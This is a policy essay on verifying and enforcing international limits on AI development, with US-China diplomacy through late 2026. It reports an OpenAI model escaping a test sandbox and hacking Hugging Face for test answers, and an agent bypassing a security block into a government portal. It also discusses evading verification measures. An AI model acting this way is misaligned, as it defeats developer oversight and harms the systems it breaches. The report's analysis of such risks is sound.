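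The prospect of a permanent wealth gap could do harm beforehand. If people expect their wealth when AGI arrives to fix their family's position forever, they have a strong reason to take reckless risks and to fight any safety rule that delays their profits. An agreement to slow AI development would then face more opposition from AI companies' investors and employees.

*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would survive the arrival of advanced AI, and calls it unimaginative to expect people to exchange OpenAI shares for galaxies. If that is right, advance plans for dividing up space matter much less than who controls the AI systems that would enforce any division.

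If property rights did survive, the level of inequality would depend heavily on whether people could sell their claims. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. To prevent this, a government could forbid people to sell, lease or borrow against their claims, much as Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits. But the ban would also block trades that both sides wanted, such as when someone would rather have a comfortable life now than a share in a distant star.

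Plan A's dividends suggest that buyers could afford the claims of more than a small minority of people. At the 2035 rates, one year of an American's dividend would equal a century of the dividend paid abroad, and an American could offer a foreigner that much for a claim. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post had expected few people to sell, arguing that there would not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

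Governments could also hand out the claims gradually. One idea in the material published with Plan A is to distribute 10 percent of the resources at first, another 10 percent after a century and another 10 percent after a millennium. People who sold their first share, or were born too late for it, would then receive a later one. But if each new person received an equal share, someone could get more by making copies of themselves, so the rules might have to count all the copies as one person.

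## Verification, cheating and breakdown

A limit on chips, training runs or robots restrains a government only if that government expects its rivals to notice cheating. According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements operate without any oversight, and verified compliance has been declining for thirty years.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a party to an AI agreement might want to know how large a training run was, whether the developer carried out the promised safety tests, how the model scored, and what people now use it for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and gain confidence that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale AI work, either on spare chips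 in a known data centre or in a hidden one.

### Counting chips

Both tasks start with a list of chips. New chips are fairly easy to list because few factories make them, so auditors could record each one as it leaves. Many existing chips are also easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips using customer records and the size of the data centres.

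Smuggled chips make that figure look optimistic for today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is between 1.5 and 8 percent of the roughly 20 million in the world. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

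Outsiders are also unsure how much computing power China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If China declared 2 million, counted in the same way, the declaration could be complete or could leave out more than half of China's computing power.

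This uncertainty would matter less over time if every new chip went to a monitored site. In Plan A's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.6 million would be less than 1 percent of that.

A complete register would also mean that inspectors who found a large unregistered cluster would not need to prove what its owner was using it for, because the cluster itself would be illegal. Barnard and colleagues made the same argument about uranium mines in 1946.

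Inspectors would have to find out how the registered chips are being used, as well as count them. The National Institute for Public Policy objects that treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap is a mistake, because it is a general-purpose technology. Unlike a warhead, which has one use, the same chips can be used to design a medicine, answer a customer or train a forbidden model.

### Watching a declared data centre

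Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance, and think that each could work on its own if states implemented it fully. They would use several together, so that anyone who evaded one would still have to evade the others.

| Method | What it does | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Some versions are common, but rivals would need designs that both could trust, and perhaps new chips |
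| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Early prototypes exist |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much computing took place | Needs more research, new equipment and secure computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Other treaties already use them |
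| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal undeclared work | In use, but hard for third parties to check |

The first three could give precise results once engineers have built and tested them. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

The lower a treaty's limit on training runs, the more precise the inspectors' power meters must be. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 100,000 H100s reports everything the chips did in the past month. If the meters are accurate only to within 1 percent, the report could leave out the work of 1,000 chips without the inspectors noticing. In a month, 1,000 chips can do 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft allows for a training run. The same meters would be precise enough for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ operations.

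Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating a small random part of it. If a company had falsified one record in a thousand and inspectors reran 3,000 of them, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. They would need to reproduce the company's results almost exactly, which takes special software because rounding normally makes repeated runs differ slightly.

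Another approach is to limit how fast racks of chips can send data, so that they can answer users' requests but are almost useless for training. Servers have to exchange corrections to the model constantly during training, whereas each copy of the model can answer users on its own. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, one training step produces about 1.3 terabytes of corrections and might take ten seconds. A rack of 72 chips answering users needs to send only about 1.4 megabytes a second. If a treaty limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending the corrections from a single step would take 37 hours.

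Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit of this kind on two servers with four chips in total. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Image generation, the permitted use that sent the most data, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second distinguished training from permitted uses. The limit also worked against a training method that cut the traffic about a hundredfold. But four older chips are not very representative of a frontier data centre, loading a model briefly exceeded the limit, and researchers may find ways to train with even less communication.

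People disagree about how soon the verification technology could be ready. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one to two years. Friedman notes that the plan would need to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, and that by the project's own assessment much of the core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, has not started or is not on track. One proposed safeguard is to erase a rack's memory regularly so that secret results cannot build up. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, erasing the memory took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

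The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* also finds workable approaches to verification, and argues that research now would make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk. It is more pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Satellites and public records can help to find large data centres, because the buildings are big and need a large electricity supply. Baker and colleagues treat these sources only as supplements to the six methods. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, and smaller buildings would be harder to spot. This is a good reason to track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for buildings.

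The people who work on a secret project may be its weakest point. Suppose each of them has a 0.5 percent chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one will do so within three years is then 95 percent with 200 people and 26 percent with 20. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and in a real project the staff's loyalty would matter as much as their number. AI could also make relying on staff reports less useful, since a project that automated most of its work would need fewer people.

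Governments could encourage whistleblowers by making it safer and more profitable to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering them and their families asylum. It also cites an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors who receive a tip about a possible violation need access to the suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has used this right, so it is unclear whether a great power would open a sensitive military site.

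### Why research is harder to check

A ban on research, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft requires states to register only clusters larger than 16 H100s. A researcher could therefore develop many useful methods on equipment that states don't have to register, and no known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size.

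Inspectors would be more likely to detect larger experiments. Some important methods require experiments of this size, and many ideas that work in small tests fail in big ones.

The paper lists 28 measures that might help. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could submit research plans in advance, or ask employees from different divisions to sign statements that no banned work was going on. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden method, so inspectors would not see the code. Inspectors would still have to make sure the system read everything and nobody had tricked it.

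A ban could work fairly well without catching everyone. The paper guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though it calls the figure speculative. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but intrusive monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than intrusive monitoring of people.

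### A response window that shrinks

Detection helps only if it leaves a state time to act before a rival's breakout becomes decisive. The economist Li Gan studies this period, the *response window*, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and at first copying provides 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer, so closing a six-month gap takes longer than six months. In a simple version, where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the time it needs is

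T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times as fast copying is as the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 4 and δ is 13.4 percent, closing the gap takes 12 months. Gan's full model also starts at 12 months.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause for three years. They stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the follower starts a secret programme later in the pause, it has the same gap to close but more chips. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it starts after 12 months, and only 5.74 if it starts after 24. Neither country's models will have changed before the programme starts, so the leader would get no warning from comparing them.

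Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to comply. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. If the other country does catch the breakout in time, it resumes development, and both are back to 1.0. When the chance of this is *p*, a country that cheats can expect

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p

This is no more than 2.5 if *p* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Even monitoring that is far from perfect can therefore make cheating unattractive.

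Monitoring has to be affordable. If inspectors make an average of *m* discoveries a month, their chance of making at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32 percent chance, *mw* must be 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains only 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level after 18.9 months.

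| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but it would cost them more than the pause was worth.

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation can last through month 31.8. By then the three-year pause has only 4.2 months left, so it would end before a breakout could succeed, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of almost 14 months, which they don't have even at the start. If slow decisions mean the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

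The two countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and check that both were doing it. In a simulated three-year pause, this reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the payoffs, which makes cooperation worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

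When rivals are close, the follower catches up sooner. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement between these two could not begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. American and Chinese public models are only about three months apart on general tests, although China has far less computing power than the United States.

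The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and there is no evidence about how much governments value survival or control of AI. In another version, Gan replaces the assumed risk that a race ends in catastrophe with the 80 percent risk from the simulations. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After safety research has made a race less deadly, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

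Deterrence in Gan's model is also weaker than it appears, because a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent would require about eight times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. This would cost the two sides 6.7 each, and they gain only 1.5 from the agreement. If governments could be irrational or desperate, the monitoring they can afford in the model would provide little protection.

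The window would shrink because computing power would grow while the models stayed the same, as would happen under Plan A for about five years in the late 2030s. This trend is more credible than any particular date. The parties could respond by requiring faster detection each year, ending the pause earlier, or adding fewer chips.

### What inspection gives away

In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it takes. But Gan notes that the political scientists Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. A rival could use a register of every large chip cluster to choose what to bomb. A device that records the traffic in a data centre could also be used to steal the data passing through it.

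The two sides would have to decide who builds the computers that check the records. The inspected country could build them to hide violations, and the inspectors' country could build them to leak secrets. A strict limit on outgoing data would protect a model's weights better than a training method. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each would take about 250 years to leak, but a few pages describing a new training method would take a minute or two.

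Engineers are looking for ways to prove one fact without revealing others. A chip could confirm its rough location with a coded signature, so that inspectors would not have to visit it or know its exact address. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a computation followed certain rules, without revealing the private data used in it. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself. Checking only a tiny random sample might make this practical, but experts consulted about the idea expected the overhead for long texts to be several orders of magnitude higher still.

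Plan A's open research would leave fewer secrets to protect, but any hidden project could also use the published methods. Model weights, users' private requests and military work would still need protection.

Baker and colleagues also worry about the power that verification could give its operators. A system that can monitor every large data centre would help a government that wanted to control its own citizens, and one that can also switch chips off would be more dangerous. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

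### Hidden projects and the life of a deal

Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. A reader quotes the range in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*.

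That is a small share of a very large total. At the rate used earlier for a single H100, 1.5 million H100s could do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations a month, 1,500 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. The authors still expect such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the legal projects would have so many more chips. The reader asked what would stop the hidden project from reinventing the methods everyone else had agreed not to use. Nothing obvious would stop it, and the authors say their team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

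One of them estimates about a 20 percent chance that a hidden project would overtake the deal or force the parties to abandon it. He thinks the deal is more likely to simply break down. He uses a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously declining within its first ten years.

If the risk of collapse were the same every year, 50 percent over ten years would be just under 7 percent a year, and a five-year deal would have a 71 percent chance of surviving. These figures are judgements by people who want the plan to succeed, and there are few comparable treaties to learn from. But if they are roughly right, the larger risk is that a new president or party leader will not want to stay in the agreement, and better monitoring cannot change that. Monitoring addresses the smaller risk of cheating, for example by exposing a secret data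 centre.

### Destroying the new chips

A breakdown would be more dangerous under Plan A than under a halt, because the parties would have spent years building data centres. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 100 between 2030 and 2033, and by about 100 again by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

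One proposal to prevent this is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only as long as they received coded messages from the other country. If the deal collapsed, each side could cut off the other's chips and destroy the data centres that house them. Each side could also blow up its own data centres as it left, to stop the other from seizing them.

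One of the authors argues that remote locations would be worse. The two countries might fight over data centres that both had some hope of holding, or decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Each country would also keep a stock of chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal. Davidson gives these shares for 2040:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
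|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power during the deal | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage, left after destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Friedman objects that such exposed data centres would encourage a state to strike first. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack and hit back. A data centre on a rival's border cannot survive one, so in a crisis its owner would feel pressure to use it before losing it. A false alarm could have the same effect.

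A state would gain less by moving first if the other could respond quickly. If each side can shut down the other's chips within minutes, an attacker soon loses its own data centres and gains little. A response that takes a day may come too late, because by 2040 a day could be long enough for the attacker to go through an intelligence explosion. The attacker could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance, or copied its improved models to a safe place. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres, so that it could not defend them while it completed an intelligence explosion.

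His greatest worry is that the victim might choose not to retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps each side from launching. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. China would also go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. China might therefore prefer to keep its data centres and join the race.

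Destroying data centres would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. Those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a mistake by the monitoring system could then wreck two economies before anyone had time to check it.

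Davidson tentatively prefers to start with the opposite approach, freezing the supply of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. There would be far less to destroy if the deal failed. In Gan's model, where the window shrinks only because computing power grows, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. But better methods are easier to steal than chips, and some, such as letting models reason in numbers instead of words, would make AI harder to oversee. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with the freeze because states could easily add chips later if it went badly, whereas persuading them to destroy existing chips would be very hard.

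## Who would sign, and on what terms

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the heads of several American AI companies had asked for a slowdown. But no government had accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. Such a limit would need at least the United States and China to sign, and their reasons for signing or refusing differ.

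### Washington's two fears

American officials fear losing their AI lead to China, and some also fear losing control of the technology. So far the first fear has had more influence on policy. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when President Trump agreed in September to set up an AI alert system with China, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the alert system, said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will see any limit that narrows the lead as a threat to security.

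The other fear became harder to dismiss in July, when an OpenAI model used previously unknown security flaws to escape from an isolated test environment. It then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo sees this as a small version of what more capable systems might do. A lead over China does not protect against this kind of accident at an American company.

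Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a pause would shrink the lead. With the model's starting values, a leader six months ahead would lose about two and a half months of its lead if it stopped completely for three months. However, the lead on public tests is only about three months.

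Kokotajlo's team suggests a domestic rule that would make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and development. A company that now splits its computing power equally between the two would have to cut its research computing by 60 percent. China could adopt the same rule without a treaty, though Washington would still want to check that China was following it.

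MIRI doubts that one country acting alone would be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. That objection applies mainly to a long halt. A government could reasonably start with domestic rules for a few months, provided it used the time to negotiate.

### What Beijing would accept

A trailing state can gain a lot from an enforced tie. In the earlier example, State B earned 20 a year and expected to earn 50 if development continued without a catastrophe. Suppose the agreement sets a common ceiling high enough for B to catch up, and each state then earns 50. B should sign however small it thinks the risk of catastrophe is, because it would earn the same 50 without the danger. State A, which expected to pull ahead and earn 90, should sign only if it puts the risk at about 44 percent or more.

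Chinese officials ask for equality in their public statements, though seldom in terms specific enough for a treaty on AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for a relationship with "moderate competition" and for "equality, mutual respect and mutual benefit" in trade, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He was not discussing limits on AI, but it would be awkward for him to sign a text that set stricter limits for China than for the United States.

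*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI", 2026), a commentary from the state-run outlet China Economic Net, welcomes talks with Washington on safety, misuse and emergencies. It also objects to technology and trade barriers, which it says raise the cost of innovation, and asks both countries to give up zero-sum thinking. It proposes joint risk assessment and shared rules, but no ceiling on development. An American offer that kept every chip restriction in place would be hard to reconcile with these complaints.

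The state broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for US-China AI?"), gives more attention to loss of control, and its examples are largely American. They include the Hugging Face hack and an OpenAI agent that got around a security block and entered a government portal while collecting Australian health data in June. CCTV also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that no country wants AI to take over. Coverage like this gives Beijing reason to want limits on American laboratories as well as to fear its own.

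Some Chinese scholars have endorsed specific limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University were among the Chinese and Western experts who signed a statement in Beijing calling for several "red lines". Under one of them, no AI system could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories spoke for themselves, so the statement shows that some prominent people in China accept the idea, but not that the government would agree to it.

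Distrust of American intentions is about more than a treaty's wording. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the American policy advocate Mark Beall describes telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark, reported by an American who favours a deal, but it suggests that some people in Beijing see arms control as something a superpower does when it is in decline.

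Even if American and Chinese models were equally capable, American companies could run far more copies of them. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own about 5 percent, so those five could run about 14 times as many copies as all Chinese companies combined. If AI systems do most of the research and much of the work, China could reasonably call that second place. A deal that offered real parity would have to let China obtain more chips, which Washington has spent years trying to prevent.

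### Pressure through trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib expect China to reject any agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States seek a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage it. Trade restrictions are one obvious form the threat could take.

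The example of the two states shows why a threat might help. Suppose A offers a freeze that leaves B with 20 a year and threatens trade restrictions that would cost B 15 a year if it refuses. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe, refusing is now worth

50(1 − p) − 15

to B, so B should sign if it puts the risk at 30 percent or more. Without the threat, the figure was 60 percent. A payment of 15 a year would have the same effect, but A would have to make it every year, while a threat costs A nothing if it works.

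A needs less pressure if it offers better terms. If A offers B 40 a year instead of 20, a threatened loss of 10 is enough to make signing at least as good for B as refusing, however low B thinks the risk is. All of this assumes that B believes the threat. If B thinks there is only a one in three chance that A will carry out the original threat, the expected loss falls from 15 to 5, and B will accept the freeze only if it puts the risk at 50 percent or more.

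China has good reason to doubt such a threat, because it can retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China raised its own to 125 percent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Within about five weeks the two governments agreed to cut the new tariffs to 30 and 10 percent. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption also led to Washington's later decision to loosen its chip controls.

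Washington has also been willing to ease its export restrictions for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, after first asking for 20 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). By December it had approved sales of the more powerful H200. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that China would lose less by paying for relief from trade pressure than by accepting a limit on AI.

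Chips may be giving the United States less leverage over China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because China was building its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, so the United States still has some leverage. Broader trade restrictions would hurt China more, but they would also raise prices for American consumers and endanger the tariff truce both countries are trying to preserve.

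Even successful pressure could produce a weak agreement. Japan accepted an inferior ratio of battleships in 1922 and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. If China signed under duress, it would have a similar reason to leave once it depended less on American trade. It would also need to believe that the pressure would stop after it signed, since otherwise it would gain nothing by signing. Trade pressure could help get China to negotiate, but both governments would stay in the agreement only if they still liked its terms afterwards.

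### What chip suppliers and middle powers can demand

The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could all slow both superpowers by withholding their parts of the chip supply chain, but this would not stop them quickly. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have. Withholding South Korean memory could have a faster effect, but the millions of chips already in data centres would keep running.

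These countries also depend on the United States. ASML buys the light sources for its most advanced machines from its own subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington and the Dutch company could each cut off the other. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on American military support. Taiwan, which has the most important factories, is in the weakest diplomatic position. Trump told Xi in November that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

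Verification may give Taiwan and South Korea their best leverage. Counting chips under a treaty would require records from the factories that make the chips and their memory, and neither superpower would trust a count that left those factories out. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore ask for security guarantees, a share of the benefits or a say in the rules before admitting inspectors.

Countries without a place in the supply chain have less to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at how the Trump administration might replace a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. It recommended that Washington keep tiers and use chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states".

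Other states can improve their position by dealing with both Washington and Beijing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, so a government that Washington refuses can still get good models. Some of these states also host data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such centres in November. Under a compute limit, the host states would have to allow inspections of the centres, and could ask for something in return.

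### A coalition without everyone

MIRI argues that a halt could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud computing could stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Outsiders could not replace their existing chips as these wore out or became obsolete. This is its answer to the common objection that some country will always stay outside the agreement and build superintelligence.

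MIRI acknowledges that countries outside the agreement would cause problems. A member might secretly move its research to an unmonitored country. A few researchers might emigrate and take rare expertise with them. Companies in non-member countries could undercut those that had to pay for compliance, giving the latter a reason to lobby their governments against joining. Monitoring non-members would also be expensive, especially at the start, when there would be many of them and few members to share the work. Small countries might stay out for this reason alone.

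The remedies combine rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and richer members would pay for much of the monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from outsiders, so that a careless foreign company could not profit by undercutting careful ones. The ban on helping with forbidden research would still apply to people abroad, and former AI developers would receive funding for safer work. If outsiders still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could resort to the draft's Protective Actions.

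The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, is some evidence that a club of countries can set rules for outsiders. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its public lists of poor performers. However, those lists seldom affect great powers, and money laundering continues.

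MIRI's own comparison with North Korea is less encouraging, because heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The world has survived that failure, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive a country building superintelligence despite sanctions. A coalition would therefore need to be much better at preventing this than countries have been at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot completely remove the risk.

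Chips wearing out would not solve the problem soon enough either. Suppose outsiders hold 5 percent of the world's AI chips, or about a million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of them fail each year. After five years about 590,000 would be left. At the rate used earlier, they could perform almost 6 × 10²⁶ operations a month, nearly 600 times the limit for a whole training run in MIRI's draft. This is why MIRI considers it vital that China and every other country with a very large stock of chips join, although its coalition can do without most of the world's governments.

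### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China began official talks on AI before the Trump administration took an interest in them. CCTV traces the talks to a summit near San Francisco in 2023, which led to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials discussed the subject during trade consultations in September.

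At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes it sound more ambitious than it is, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. He signed an order on 29 September telling the US government to use the term too. The Chinese text says "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

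The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the Dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the Dialogue that month, so officials may have counted Shenzhen as the promised November exchange. Their accounts of the results differ considerably:

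| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and to set AI safety rules together | A call by Xi for closer coordination on safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control |

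The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) that Trump announced the agreement on joint safety rules at a White House press conference. Xinhua's report of the meeting has one sentence on AI, which describes what Xi thought the countries should do and mentions neither joint rules nor military AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

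Bessent described the understanding on military AI to CNBC, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by the end of November neither government had explained how it would work. A case that CCTV took from CNN shows why the details matter. American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer then discovered that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation nearly went ahead because of an AI error, even though people were involved at every stage.

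The incident channel is similarly vague. It is unclear which incidents would qualify, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out in September. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating.

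A hotline between governments can't pass on a warning until a company detects an incident and reports it. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed the June intrusion into the Australian portal only in August, and told Australia on 10 September. A hotline would have made no difference during the first two months, because nobody had anything to report.

Commentators compare the channel to the Cold War hotline, which began operating in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The first limits on American and Soviet strategic weapons followed nine years later. A channel can reduce misunderstandings and build habits that later negotiators use, but it doesn't impose any limits itself.

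*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), by a former Israeli regulator who chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, suggests how the two countries could move from talks to limits. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

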